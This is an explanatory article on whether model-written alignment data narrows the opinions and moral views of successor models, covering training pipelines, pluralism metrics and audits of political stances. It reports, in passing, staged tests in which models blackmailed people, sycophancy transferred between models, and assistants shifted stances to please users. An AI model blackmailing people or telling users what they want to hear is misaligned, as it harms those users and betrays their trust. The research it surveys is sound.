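# Whether AI-Written Training Data Narrows the Opinions and Moral Views of Later Models

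## How models come to write the training data of later models

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train it by adjusting its numerical parameters until its output resembles a body of example text. People wrote most of that text for other purposes, on the web and in books. A much smaller part, called alignment data, teaches the model how to behave as an assistant, including how to answer, when to refuse, and what tone to take. Hired workers once produced most of the alignment data, but models now produce much of it.

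The arrangement raises few worries for arithmetic, because anyone can check the sums. It is harder to check answers to contested questions, such as whether a country should admit more immigrants, because informed people disagree about values as well as facts. If one model supplies the answers or grades from which the next model learns, the first model's lean on immigration may pass to the second, and perhaps to a third. Below, a *labeler* is a model that writes, ranks, grades or filters training data for another model, and a *successor* is the model that learns from that data. A *generation* is one full cycle of producing data and training a successor on it.

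### From raw text to an assistant

In pre-training, the first stage, the developer trains a new model to predict what comes next in an enormous collection of text. The result is a *base model*, which only continues text. Given the words "Should our country admit more immigrants?", it may go on with a newspaper column, a forum quarrel or a list of further exam questions. Over a hundred attempts, its continuations will vary in roughly the way the underlying writing does, including the ugly parts. Coyne (2026) notes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that a model at this stage tends simply to reproduce the patterns in its data.

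*Supervised fine-tuning* trains the base model to answer prompts. Developers collect prompts, attach an example answer to each, and train the model to make those answers more probable, token by token. If the example answer to a question about immigration opens with the gains to employers, the model becomes more likely to open its own answers on immigration that way.

Writing good examples is slow, and people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a third. Hence *preference data*: pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. Developers use the pairs to train a *reward model*, a separate model that gives any answer a score. In the usual form, the scores r(A) and r(B) translate into a probability that A wins the comparison:

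$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a gap of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the marks in the data.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the assistant produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Developers usually penalise the assistant for straying from a *reference model*, normally a frozen copy of the assistant from the start of this stage. Otherwise, it would drift toward odd text that the reward model scores too highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people marked the pairs. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and trains the assistant on the pairs themselves.

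A model can replace the human annotator who picks the better answer in each pair, and every later step of training stays the same. This is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. *Constitutional AI*, a paper from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes the best-known version. In its supervised phase, a model answers prompts, criticises its own answers and revises them, and the developer fine-tunes the original model on the revisions. In the reinforcement phase, the fine-tuned model produces pairs of answers, a model picks the better answer in each pair, and those picks train the reward model. People write the principles that guide the process, which are called the "constitution". In a 2023 post, *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic reported that the resulting model had received no human data on harmlessness.

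### Where a labeler's judgement enters

A labeler can affect a successor at four places in this pipeline, and the immigration prompt passes through all of them. ("Judgement" here means output and nothing grander: the text a labeler wrote, the answer it marked.)

The most direct way a model contributes to a later model's training data is by writing the example answers. If a prompt asks about immigration, for example, the model decides whether to take a side, whether a two-sided answer starts with labour shortages or rents, and whether to treat the effect on wages as settled or disputed. The later model is then trained to imitate that answer.

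*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic built one such dataset, in which users seek advice on ethical dilemmas. The team split the company's constitution into sections. Claude drafted a user request related to a section, such as one about a copyright dispute over AI-generated content, and then reviewed the draft. After a first answer was generated with an added instruction to respect the constitution, Claude rewrote it to fit the section as closely as possible. The team then tested successor models in staged scenarios, some of which offered a chance to blackmail someone. The final rewrite mattered most. Without it, the successor misbehaved in 19% of tests, compared with 1% under the full procedure. Without the review of the prompts, the rate was 2%, not distinguishable from 1% given the error bars. None of the tests touched on immigration, but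 they show how much a successor's conduct can depend on a single pass by a labeler over the example answers.

Models also rank answers to produce training data for later models. Suppose answer A argues for higher admissions, answer B argues for lower ones, and both are accurate and well written. Ten human annotators might split six to four. Coyne points out that the developer can then record either the majority verdict, which drops the four dissenting votes, or the percentage, which keeps them. A single model casts one vote, so there is no split to record unless the developer queries it repeatedly or reads its probabilities. Using models to rank answers is routine. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that some of the Olmo 3 models, an open family from the Allen Institute for AI, learned in part from 125,000 pairs judged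 by OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

Coyne also asks why an annotator's label should count at all. Annotators might extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for. They might supply evidence, either about facts or about what a community believes. Or they might have some authority of their own, as a representative sample of the public. Coyne writes about people, but the question is more pressing when the annotator is a model. On immigration, authority seems the most attractive basis, but it is the one a model has the weakest claim to, since a model is not a random sample of any population. A model is much better suited to extending the designers' judgement, so it matters whether the designers have a view on immigration that they mean to extend.

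Even when people write the principles used for grading, the labeler still has to interpret them. Anthropic (2023) had about 1,000 American adults vote on existing rules or propose their own, then turned the statements with enough support in each of two opinion groups into a constitution of 75 principles. One of them reads "Choose the response that is the least dangerous or hateful." Applied to A and B, it leaves open whether it is hateful to argue that newcomers strain the housing supply. Some readers would think so, and others would find the charge itself unfair, so the grade depends on the labeler's reading. Labelers may also help write the principles. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a later document, lists "several Claude models" among its authors.

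Filtering is the least visible of the four. A developer might have a labeler discard one-sided answers about immigration and keep the rest, and a reader of the finished dataset could not see what had been removed. Filters also share the weaknesses of the models they rely on. When Kutasov and colleagues used a model as judge to screen about 10,000 transcripts, training on the remaining ones cut misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Screening by the reward model's scores worked even less well, which they attributed to that model's poor grasp of how to behave in such situations. Filters can also be openly political. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes removing examples on several grounds, one of which was reasoning that reflected "Chinese political values".

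### How much alignment data models now write

The best public evidence on current commercial models comes from the training-content summaries required by the EU's AI Act. Article 53(1)(d) requires providers of general-purpose models to publish these summaries on an official template (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*). Enforcement began on 2 August 2026.

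OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 among the models that generated synthetic data for Astra. OpenAI says it also uses unreleased internal models and third-party models, which may supply examples for instruction following, reasoning, coding and safety. So earlier OpenAI models help train later ones. But synthetic data includes much besides alignment data, and the document doesn't indicate how much of Astra's synthetic data, if any, concerns contested questions.

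Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 confirms that language models, including unreleased Anthropic models, generated some of the data. It also lists preference data for reinforcement learning but does not state who labeled it. *Claude Opus 5* (2026), an assessment by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, faults the company for not listing the models that generated the data. Anthropic's January announcement, *Claude's new constitution* (2026), is clearer. It reports that Claude produces conversations in which the constitution might be relevant, responses in line with its values, and "rankings of possible responses", all of which can be used to train future versions of Claude. The work of Kutasov and colleagues covers the use of models to filter data.

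People still help create training data. OpenAI describes working with experienced professionals and outside vendors to create data. According to a passage of the Claude Opus 4.8 system card reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policies, paid workers do preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Kutasov and colleagues also write that when Anthropic trained Claude 4, the vast majority of the data for making the model helpful, honest and harmless was standard chat-based RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) data. The term suggests human ratings, but it is unclear how many of the ratings came from people.

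Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says what share of its training data is synthetic, and the law does not require them to. The forms they filled in have fields for the modality of the synthetic data and the models that generated it, but none for its quantity. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab complains of unclear language about synthetic data in the summaries, despite the dedicated fields, and reports finding a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax. Open projects disclose more because their developers release the data itself. For example, two Chinese models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote most of the roughly 2.3 million example answers used to train the reasoning version of *Olmo 3*.

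So any percentage for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 is a guess. It might be the wrong number to want anyway. Kutasov and colleagues found that 3 million tokens of the advice dataset improved behaviour as much as a dataset 28 times larger that closely imitated the test. Anthropic puts the text behind Claude Opus 5 at more than 10 trillion tokens. A few million tokens would hardly register in a total like that, and they can still change how a model behaves. (Some developers also translate English alignment data, which carries the same choices into other languages.)

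### Two claims about narrowing

People who worry about this arrangement tend to conflate two claims. The first is that a single round of AI labeling *narrows* opinions, so that a successor gives a smaller range of answers to contested questions than it would have given without the labeler's data. The second is that the narrowing *compounds* as each successor labels data for the next, so that the range of answers shrinks with every generation.

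The second claim needs an extra premise about how the successor ranks answers, as an invented example shows. Suppose a labeler marks the pro-admission answer as better in 60 of 100 evenly matched pairs. Before training, the successor argued for higher admissions in 50 answers out of 100, and afterwards it does so in 80, so one round has narrowed its answers. The successor then becomes the labeler for a fresh model with the same starting point and training procedure. The result now depends on how often the successor marks the pro-admission answer as better. If it does so in 60 pairs, the next model also reaches 80, as does every model after it. If it does so in 70 pairs, the tilt grows, and if it does so in 55, the tilt fades. The first round does not supply this figure, because answering and ranking are separate tasks and an 80–20 split in a model's answers does not determine the split in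 its marks.

Real pipelines also differ from a closed loop. A developer may start the next model from a new base model, so the old one's parameters do not carry over. Human annotators add their own judgments, and the text of a constitution stays the same until somebody edits it. Later training can also undo some of the loss of variety. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) found in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that fine-tuning on data from more varied sources restored a median 40% of the variety that an earlier round had removed from an Olmo 3 model, though they measured variety across many kinds of task, not specifically in opinions.

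None of this rules out compounding. Disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic establish that earlier models in a line supply data for later ones, which compounding requires. Whether a slant grows depends on how quickly it changes from one generation to the next, and a before-and-after comparison of one successor cannot measure that. Measuring it requires running the cycle several times and tracking both the marks and the answers in each generation.

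## Three kinds of opinion diversity a model can lose

Researchers tracking narrowing across model generations have to decide what to count, because a model's answers could be called diverse in three different senses. Suppose a user asks three models, a hundred times each, whether to admit more immigrants. The first argues for higher admissions in about half of its answers and for lower admissions in the rest. The second gives the same balanced essay every time. The third always argues for higher admissions but makes the opposite case just as well on request.

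Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, called these properties distributional, Overton and steerable pluralism, and many later papers have kept the names. They concern, respectively, a model's default stance, its perspective coverage and its steerability.

### Default stance

A model's *default stance* is the position, or mix of positions, it takes on a contested question when nobody asks for a particular one. To measure it, a researcher asks the model the same question many times and records the share P(y) of answers that take each position y. The model's default variety is how widely its answers are spread across those positions.

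Distributional pluralism sets a standard for the mix: the model should give each answer about as often as some chosen population does. Take an invented poll in which 55% of people want more immigrants, 35% want fewer and 10% want no change. If Q(y) is the share of people who hold position y, the total variation distance measures how far the model is from the public:

$$TV(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y |P(y) - Q(y)|$$

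The result is the fraction of the model's answers that would have to switch position for the two mixes to match. It runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Many papers instead report the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each mix with the average of the two, and some report its square root. Figures from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

Another option is to ignore the public and measure only the spread, using entropy:

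$$H(P) = -\sum_y P(y)\log_2 P(y)$$

Entropy is 0 when every answer takes the same position and 1 bit when answers split evenly between two. In the previous section's example, the shift from 50 to 80 pro-admission answers lowers entropy from 1 bit to 0.72. Entropy is well suited to comparing generations of models because it doesn't require choosing whose opinions to use as a benchmark.

Entropy and distance can both be misleading. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, point out that a model's answers should be concentrated when people mostly agree, so low entropy alone doesn't prove a loss. They also warn that a small distance can hide a missing view. In the poll example, a model that argues for more immigrants in 60 answers, for fewer in 40 and never for the status quo is only 0.10 away from the public, although it has dropped a view held by one person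 in ten.

Tracking how closely a model's opinions match a population's can be useful, even though a public assistant probably should not aim to match any population. Sorensen and colleagues concede that a model built to do so would repeat harmful opinions as often as people hold them, and that somebody must choose the population. But if a successor's mix of opinions narrows after training on a labeler's data, that is a fact about the training, whatever mix one would have preferred.

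### Perspective coverage

*Perspective coverage* is how many of the reasonable positions on a question a single answer sets out. The corresponding ideal is Overton pluralism, after the "Overton window", a term from political science for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count a position as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a sizeable part of the population would agree with it. If W(x) is the set of reasonable positions on question x, then

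$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{\text{number of positions in } W(x) \text{ that the answer represents}}{\text{number of positions in } W(x)}$$

The hard part is drawing up W(x). *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) did this using responses from about 1,200 Americans. For three of 60 questions, each participant wrote a short statement of their own view, voted on other people's statements, and rated how well eight models' answers represented their view. The study treated people who voted alike as sharing a viewpoint. An answer covered that viewpoint if those people rated it at least 4 out of 5 on average.

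On gun control, this procedure produced six viewpoints, so an answer that represented two of them would score 2/6, or 0.33. About 61% of participants held one of the two, that stricter laws would reduce violence, and about 5% held the other. Weighting each viewpoint by the number of people who held it would raise the answer's score to about 0.66. The unweighted score is better for detecting the loss of minority views, because the weighted score penalizes a model less for omitting only rare ones.

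A model can inflate its coverage by listing every position it can generate, including some that nobody holds. Wu and Bodhwani therefore also measure validity, the share of positions in the answer that people support. Sorensen and colleagues raise a related worry about false balance, where a badly defined Overton window leads a model to treat a fringe claim as one of two respectable sides.

Human ratings are also expensive, so researchers are starting to use models to judge coverage as well. PluralEval, a benchmark described in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026), extracts opinions from crowd discussions, groups them, and uses models to judge which groups an answer expresses. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues tried Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge on the political part of their question set, it ranked the eight models much as people had, but it gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a coverage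 of 0.33 where the human ratings gave 0.23. An error of that size would matter in a study of narrowing, where the judge might share the labeler's slant.

### Steerability

*Steerability* is how faithfully a model takes up a position or viewpoint when asked to. A test needs the model's default mix P₀, its mix P₁ after the request, and a target mix T taken from the people or position requested. With D as any distance between mixes, such as total variation, Wu and Bodhwani define the gain as

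$$\Delta = D(P_0, T) - D(P_1, T)$$

A positive gain means that the request brought the model closer to the target. Suppose that 60% of a country's farmers want fewer immigrants, 30% want more and 10% want no change, and that a model's default answers match those of the whole public, which are 0.25 away from the farmers'. A user asks the model to answer as a farmer would, and it argues for fewer immigrants every time. These stereotyped answers have moved in the expected direction, but they are now 0.40 away from those of real farmers, so the gain is −0.15. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend including questions on which groups barely differ, where a faithful model should hardly move.

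A request can also name a position instead of a group ("make the case for lower admissions"). The test is then whether the model argues for that position competently and without sabotage.

### One question put to three models

The three models from the opening answer the poll question differently. The essay model always writes that there are two sides and gives the cases for more immigrants and for fewer. The majority model always argues for more. Out of 100 answers, the sampling model argues for more in 55, for fewer in 35 and for no change in 10.

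None of this determines how the models respond to requests, so suppose that when a user asks for the case for fewer immigrants, the essay model still gives both sides, the majority model complies 90 times in 100, and the sampling model responds as before.

| Model | Distance from the public (0 is a match) | Entropy (bits) | Coverage of one answer | Steering gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay model ("there are two sides") | 1.00 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
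| Majority model | 0.45 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| Sampling model | 0 | 1.34 | 0.33 | 0 |

Each model scores highest on one property. Only the majority model will help a person in the 35% write a speech, even though it looks the most opinionated. The sampling model matches the public exactly, but each user gets a one-sided answer and can't tell that the next user got the opposite one. If coverage is weighted by the number of people who hold each view, the sampling model does worse than the majority model, averaging 0.44 against 0.55, because some of its answers present less popular views.

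The essay model's distance of 1.00 depends on how its essays are coded. Nobody in the poll answered "there are two sides", so essays coded that way overlap with nobody's answers. If a researcher instead counted each essay as half a vote for more immigrants and half for fewer, the distance for the same essays would drop to 0.15 and the entropy would rise to 1 bit. Published figures on default variety depend on similar coding choices.

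Some of these properties conflict, and Sorensen and colleagues note that a single model may not be able to have all of them. If every answer sets out all the positions and sides with none, then no answer takes a position as a poll respondent does, so the mix of answers cannot match the public's. Steerability is compatible with either of these properties but doesn't follow from either. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two equal groups, where 80% of one and 20% of the other favour an option. A model that reverses the two figures matches the combined population perfectly but is 60 percentage points off for each group.

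### What happened to Llama 2

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, showed that two of these properties moved in opposite directions between the base and chat versions of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. They drew five answers from each version to each of 434 short yes-or-no questions on disputed topics. GPT-4 coded each answer as "yes", "no", "both" (presenting both perspectives) or "other" (off topic or not answering the question).

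The base model mostly gave a plain yes or no, and its five answers to a question often disagreed. Most of the chat model's answers were "both", and its five answers were much more consistent, though each covered more. They averaged 412 words, compared with 37 for the base model. Lake and colleagues concluded that tuning mainly discards unhelpful text and combines the rest into one long answer.

The two changes are partly the same, because this coding gives five two-sided essays an entropy of zero, just as it does five flat yeses. A model that learns to present both sides will therefore appear to lose variety. The result is reassuring in one way, since the fall in entropy did not come from the chat model settling on yes or on no.

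The claim that tuning lost nothing useful is less secure. It rests on a second set of 50 open-ended questions, where GPT-4 rated how helpful each base model answer was and how much of it the chat model's answer covered. The uncovered answers tended to be the ones GPT-4 rated unhelpful. But if GPT-4 rated a minority view as unhelpful, losing that view would not have counted as losing anything useful.

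Poole-Dayan and colleagues object that yes-or-no questions are unrealistic. Answering "both" does cover every position on such a question, but it leaves out the 10% in the poll example. When the researchers built the list of positions from people's own votes, the eight models they tested, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, had an average coverage of 0.39. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight represented it raised the figure only to 0.69. They tested no base models, so tuning may well have raised coverage, as Lake and colleagues found, but coverage after tuning was still fairly modest.

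A neutral tone doesn't guarantee coverage either. On the political questions, Poole-Dayan and colleagues found a moderate negative correlation (−0.41) between how neutral answers seemed and how many viewpoints they covered. OpenAI's o4-mini, which ranked as the second most slanted model in an earlier study, had the highest coverage of the eight models on a subset of the same questions. With so few models and questions, this is only suggestive, but it fits the intuition that a bland answer can leave everyone feeling unrepresented.

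### Variety of wording

Lake and colleagues also used a cruder measure of diversity that is common in this literature. For pairs of answers to the same question, they computed the share of distinct word stems that appeared in both. This similarity rose from 0.17 for the base model to 0.36 for the chat model. The chat model's answers were thus much less varied in wording, but this is weak evidence about the diversity of their opinions.

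Word overlap can make two sentences with the same argument look far more diverse than two that contradict each other. "The country should admit more immigrants" and "The country should not admit more immigrants" take opposite positions but share six of their seven distinct words, a similarity of 0.86. "Higher admissions would ease labour shortages" and "Letting more people in would help firms fill jobs" make the same argument but share only one of fourteen, a similarity of 0.07.

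Varied wording can be mistaken for varied content in fiction too. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) cites work showing that models write stories in different words around the same few plot elements. Studies of opinion can avoid this mistake by identifying the position each answer takes before counting anything, and treating paraphrases as one position. Otherwise, a dataset in which a labeler has rewritten the same argument for immigration a thousand ways would look varied even though it contains only one opinion.

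The same caution applies to Karouzos and colleagues' work on Olmo 3, which did not measure opinions specifically. In the reasoning version, which learned mostly from answers written by other models, the larger drop in variety came at supervised fine-tuning, the stage that used those answers. In the standard assistant version, the drop at the preference stage was larger. They also found that the loss is in the model's parameters and isn't a by-product of writing out reasoning before answering. These findings are still useful clues about where in training labelers' data has its effect.

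### Losses after tuning in later models

Most evidence on default variety agrees with the Llama 2 result. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues compared the answers of base and tuned models with people's answers to an international opinion survey. After tuning, the Jensen–Shannon distance (the square-root version) from American respondents rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Google's Gemma 7B. The one exception in their tests was a GPT-3 pair that moved closer to human answers on a personality questionnaire. They advise caution about that result because OpenAI had not made clear how the two models were related.

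A proper test of steerability came later. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of three newer models: Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B. They gathered more than 90 tasks whose answers can legitimately vary, many of them based on records of one person's opinions or preferences. The model received a description of the task and some examples, such as a person's earlier survey answers, and had to predict what came next. They call a model's ability to adjust its predictions to such evidence *in-context steerability*.

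Tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. Two of those gains were in predicting which chatbot answers a person would prefer, which is close to what tuning trains for. When the team ran the same procedure on ordinary tests of ability as a check, accuracy rose in 8 of 24 comparisons and fell in 2, so tuning had not caused a general decline in how well the models used examples.

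In one task, Gemma predicted a person's next answer to a survey of values from their earlier answers. The base version was right 42.1% of the time and the tuned version did almost as well, at 40.4%. But the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy grew from about 1.5 percentage points to about 22, because the tuned model no longer gave much probability to answers other than its best guess.

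The team found the same pattern when it asked the models to match whole populations and read the answer probabilities directly from the models instead of sampling answers. The tuned versions were further from the target in 20 of 21 comparisons, often several times further. The exception was an urn-drawing task, which involves no opinions.

These results are about prediction from examples. They suggest that a tuned model adapts less well to evidence about who the user is, so a user whose views differ from the default may have to state them. They do not show that a tuned model refuses to argue for lower admissions when a user plainly asks, since tuning also teaches models to follow plain requests.

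Comparing base and tuned models also cannot show how much of the loss came from labelers, since companies tune on a mix of human and model-written data. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues suggest two possible causes, which are strong tendencies that examples cannot override and too much training on tasks with one right answer. In their experiments, further training on data with natural variation brought the models back to roughly the base versions' level or better on most measures, even when the training started from the tuned version.

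Coverage has received the least attention of the three. Wu and Bodhwani found 29 papers that measure a form of pluralism against real people's views, and only four of them dealt with coverage. None of the four broke its results down by country or social group.

### Reasons as well as verdicts

People can agree on a moral question for different reasons, and counting their positions misses this. Suppose a woman declines to pay for her brother's graduate school, and two friends both find this acceptable. One thinks that her money is hers to spend, and the other that she has children to support. A poll would record agreement. If she were rich and childless, the second friend might change his mind while the first would not. Someone asking for advice also learns more from hearing both reasons than from hearing only that both friends approve.

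Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, measured both layers. They collected 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe their own conduct for others to judge, and had a model reword them to make the tested models less likely to recall the originals. Ten models then judged each dilemma as many times as human commenters had, each time giving a verdict (acceptable or unacceptable) and a written justification.

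The models' verdicts matched people's well where people agreed. Where commenters split almost evenly, the GPT models' share of "acceptable" verdicts differed from the human share by about 34 percentage points on average. On these cases, even the best models often gave the same verdict nearly every time, usually "acceptable".

Russo and colleagues sorted the values mentioned in the justifications into 60 categories. Models and people shared nine of their ten most common values, but the top ten made up 81.6% of the models' mentions and only 35.2% of the people's. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions, compared with 5.5% of the people's. Entropy, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, averaged 0.46 for the models' values and 0.57 for the people's, and the gap was widest on the dilemmas that divided people most.

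The human responses in this comparison came from self-selected Reddit users, and a model extracted the values from the text, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. The study also compared models with people, not tuned models with their base versions, so it doesn't show at which stage of training the reasons became less varied. But its method can be applied directly to successive generations of models, and it could detect a loss that counting verdicts would miss, such as when a later model still splits its verdicts evenly but justifies nearly all of them by appeal to autonomy.

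## Whose opinions today's models express

When a labeler narrows later models' opinions, the narrowing starts from the labeler's own default stance, so it helps to know how current models answer questions about topics such as immigration and abortion. Researchers have mostly studied this by giving models survey questions and comparing their answers with the public's. This method gives clear numbers, but studies that use more natural conversations confirm only some of them.

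### Polling a model

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduces OpinionQA, a dataset built from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in 15 polls by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Pew asked thousands of Americans about subjects such as guns, privacy and health, and recorded each person's age, income, religion and politics. OpinionQA therefore contains the mix of answers for the whole country and for 60 groups within it.

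Santurkar and colleagues gave the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and recorded the probability each model assigned to each answer letter. This gave them a model's full distribution of answers to a question from one query, without repeated sampling. They interpret the answers as reflecting the people who shaped the model, from writers on the web to paid annotators, rather than opinions of the model's own.

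Survey options usually come in order, from "a great deal" down to "not at all", and total variation distance ignores that order. Santurkar and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance (WD) instead. It numbers the options from 1 to N, then multiplies each share of probability that has to move by the number of steps it moves. Their alignment score averages this over a set of questions Q:

$$A(D_1, D_2; Q) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - \frac{WD(D_1(q), D_2(q))}{N-1}\right)$$

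Here D₁(q) and D₂(q) are two mixes of answers to question q, and N−1 is the largest distance possible. A model's *representativeness* is its score when D₁ is the model's default mix and D₂ is the population's, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

The invented immigration poll shows how the choice of distance measure affects the results. Its options, in order, are more immigrants (55%), no change (10%) and fewer (35%). Under the measure that accounts for this order, a model that always answers "more" scores 0.60 for similarity to the public, and one that always answers "no change" scores 0.55. Under total variation, which ignores the order, their distances from the public are 0.45 and 0.90. The model that always picks the middle option therefore looks slightly worse than the other model under the first measure and twice as bad under the second.

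### The first tuned models

None of the nine models matched the general public's opinions well. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the public than any model was, and most of the models matched the public about as well as Democrats match Republicans on climate change.

OpenAI's tuned models also leaned toward liberal, educated and wealthier respondents. Its base model davinci came closest to moderates (0.792). The later text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had tuned with human feedback, came closest to liberals, at 0.721 against 0.683 for conservatives. But it matched every ideological group less well than davinci did, including liberals, whom davinci had matched at 0.774. On most questions, text-davinci-003 put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer. It approved of Joe Biden about 99% of the time, which made it more unanimous than real liberals. Compared with davinci, it had both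 a different default stance and much less default variety.

Tuning doesn't always change whose opinions a model expresses, since AI21's tuned model behaved much like the base models. Santurkar and colleagues note that the groups closest to OpenAI's tuned models resembled the annotators OpenAI had described in an earlier paper, who were mostly young and college-educated. They can't confirm the link because OpenAI's production data is private. The annotators' backgrounds also can't fully explain why every model matched some groups poorly, such as people over 65, the widowed and frequent churchgoers. Hardly any annotators were over 65, but the base models, which weren't trained on annotators' ratings, also matched that group poorly.

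Steering the models toward a particular group's opinions helped a little. On 500 contentious questions, the team told the models which of 22 groups to answer as, using a previous survey answer, a short biography or an instruction to pretend. They kept whichever method worked best on each question, which favors steering. Most models moved toward the requested group, but usually by a similar amount for every group, so the groups a model had matched worst were still matched less well than the others.

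*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus et al., 2023) introduced GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset built from cross-national surveys, to compare a model's answers with those of people in different countries. The paper tested a model tuned with Constitutional AI, in which a model does much of the labeling. By default, the model's answers were most like those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Asking for a particular country's perspective brought the answers closer to that country's, sometimes through stereotypes. Translating the questions did not reliably make the answers most like those of people who speak the language.

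### Six developers' models on abortion

All of those models are now obsolete. The most useful comparison between developers for 2026 is Timoneda's *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, which covers 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems. In the abortion conversations, a simulated user spends seven messages revealing a political identity, from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, then asks "So should abortion be legal?" and presses twice for a direct answer. Users in a control group reveal no political identity. Two judge models scored each position from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

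| System | Replies that take no position | Average stance when it takes one, lowest to highest by user identity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 7% | 4.82 to 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 to 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 to 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 85% | 0.07 to 4.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 92% | moderate, from very few replies |
| Gemma 4 (Google) | 100% | none |

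Timoneda calls the replies in the middle column refusals, a label that includes both statements like "I can't discuss that" and careful accounts of both sides that endorse neither. Someone who cares about perspective coverage might count many of these replies as good answers.

GPT-5.5 is the only one of the six models that routinely takes a side. With users who had revealed nothing about themselves, it averaged 6.79, which is fairly favourable to legal abortion. It told strongly liberal users that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases, and gave strongly conservative users a compromise close to the midpoint. GPT-5.5 generated some of the training data for GPT-6 Astra. The 6.79 average is probably the best guide to the views it expresses as a labeler, because a training prompt may reveal little about who is asking.

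Grok's few positions were restrictive on average, even with liberal users, while DeepSeek's shifted across almost the whole scale to match the user. These figures come from only 122 of about 900 replies for Grok and 178 of about 900 for DeepSeek. Timoneda also reran the analysis with every refusal scored at whichever extreme would most weaken the result. On abortion, only the finding that GPT-5.5 accommodates its users held up.

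Claude took a position in 35% of its replies to strongly conservative users and in about 3% of its replies to everyone else. Some of those positions were liberal and some conservative, so Claude did not consistently agree with conservative users.

A system's replies can also stop being neutral before it refuses a question. In an exploratory analysis, Timoneda scored the systems' replies to users' small talk, before the direct question was asked. By the last of those messages, DeepSeek's replies averaged 2.92 with strongly conservative users and 6.91 with strongly liberal ones, though it then declined to answer most of the direct questions.

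No system behaved the same way on every topic. On Catalan independence, Claude declined to answer 96% of the time regardless of who was asking, DeepSeek answered readily and agreed with the user, and Grok leaned against independence with everyone. On climate change, GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral gave the scientific consensus to sceptics and believers alike. Grok scored 9.64 out of 10 for agreement with that consensus when it had no information about the user, and 6.78 with strong sceptics. All six systems adapted to the user's view of pineapple on pizza. Timoneda takes this as evidence that their restraint on politics is a policy and not an inability to adapt.

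The policy can change between releases. Timoneda had saved the same abortion conversations with Grok 3 from February 2026. When Grok 3 took a position with strongly liberal users, it averaged 9.2, while Grok 4.3 averaged between 3.9 and 4.7 with them, depending on the question. The difference nearly disappears when refusals are scored as 5, with overall averages of 5.10 for Grok 3 and 4.72 for Grok 4.3. The February data was not part of the preregistered study and had a single judge, and nobody outside xAI can tell whether the company intended the shift. Still, the shift is much larger than a labeler's mild slant would need to produce, and it happened within one company's line of models. Changes like this could erase a slant that a later model picked up from its labeler.

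### Developers' tests of their own models

Timoneda describes evaluations of political bias published by OpenAI and Anthropic. For *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI wrote roughly 500 prompts in five variants with different political slants and graded the answers for bias. For *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic used paired prompts to request opposing positions, and scored its own and competitors' models on even-handedness and how often they refused. A pair on immigration might be one request to argue for higher admissions and one to argue for lower admissions, and a model does well if it helps equally with both.

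These are sensible things to measure, and the paired prompts come close to testing steerability. But each prompt stands alone, so neither evaluation can detect a model that treats people differently once it learns their politics from the conversation. A model could write equally good speeches for both sides and still agree more with liberal users than with conservative ones.

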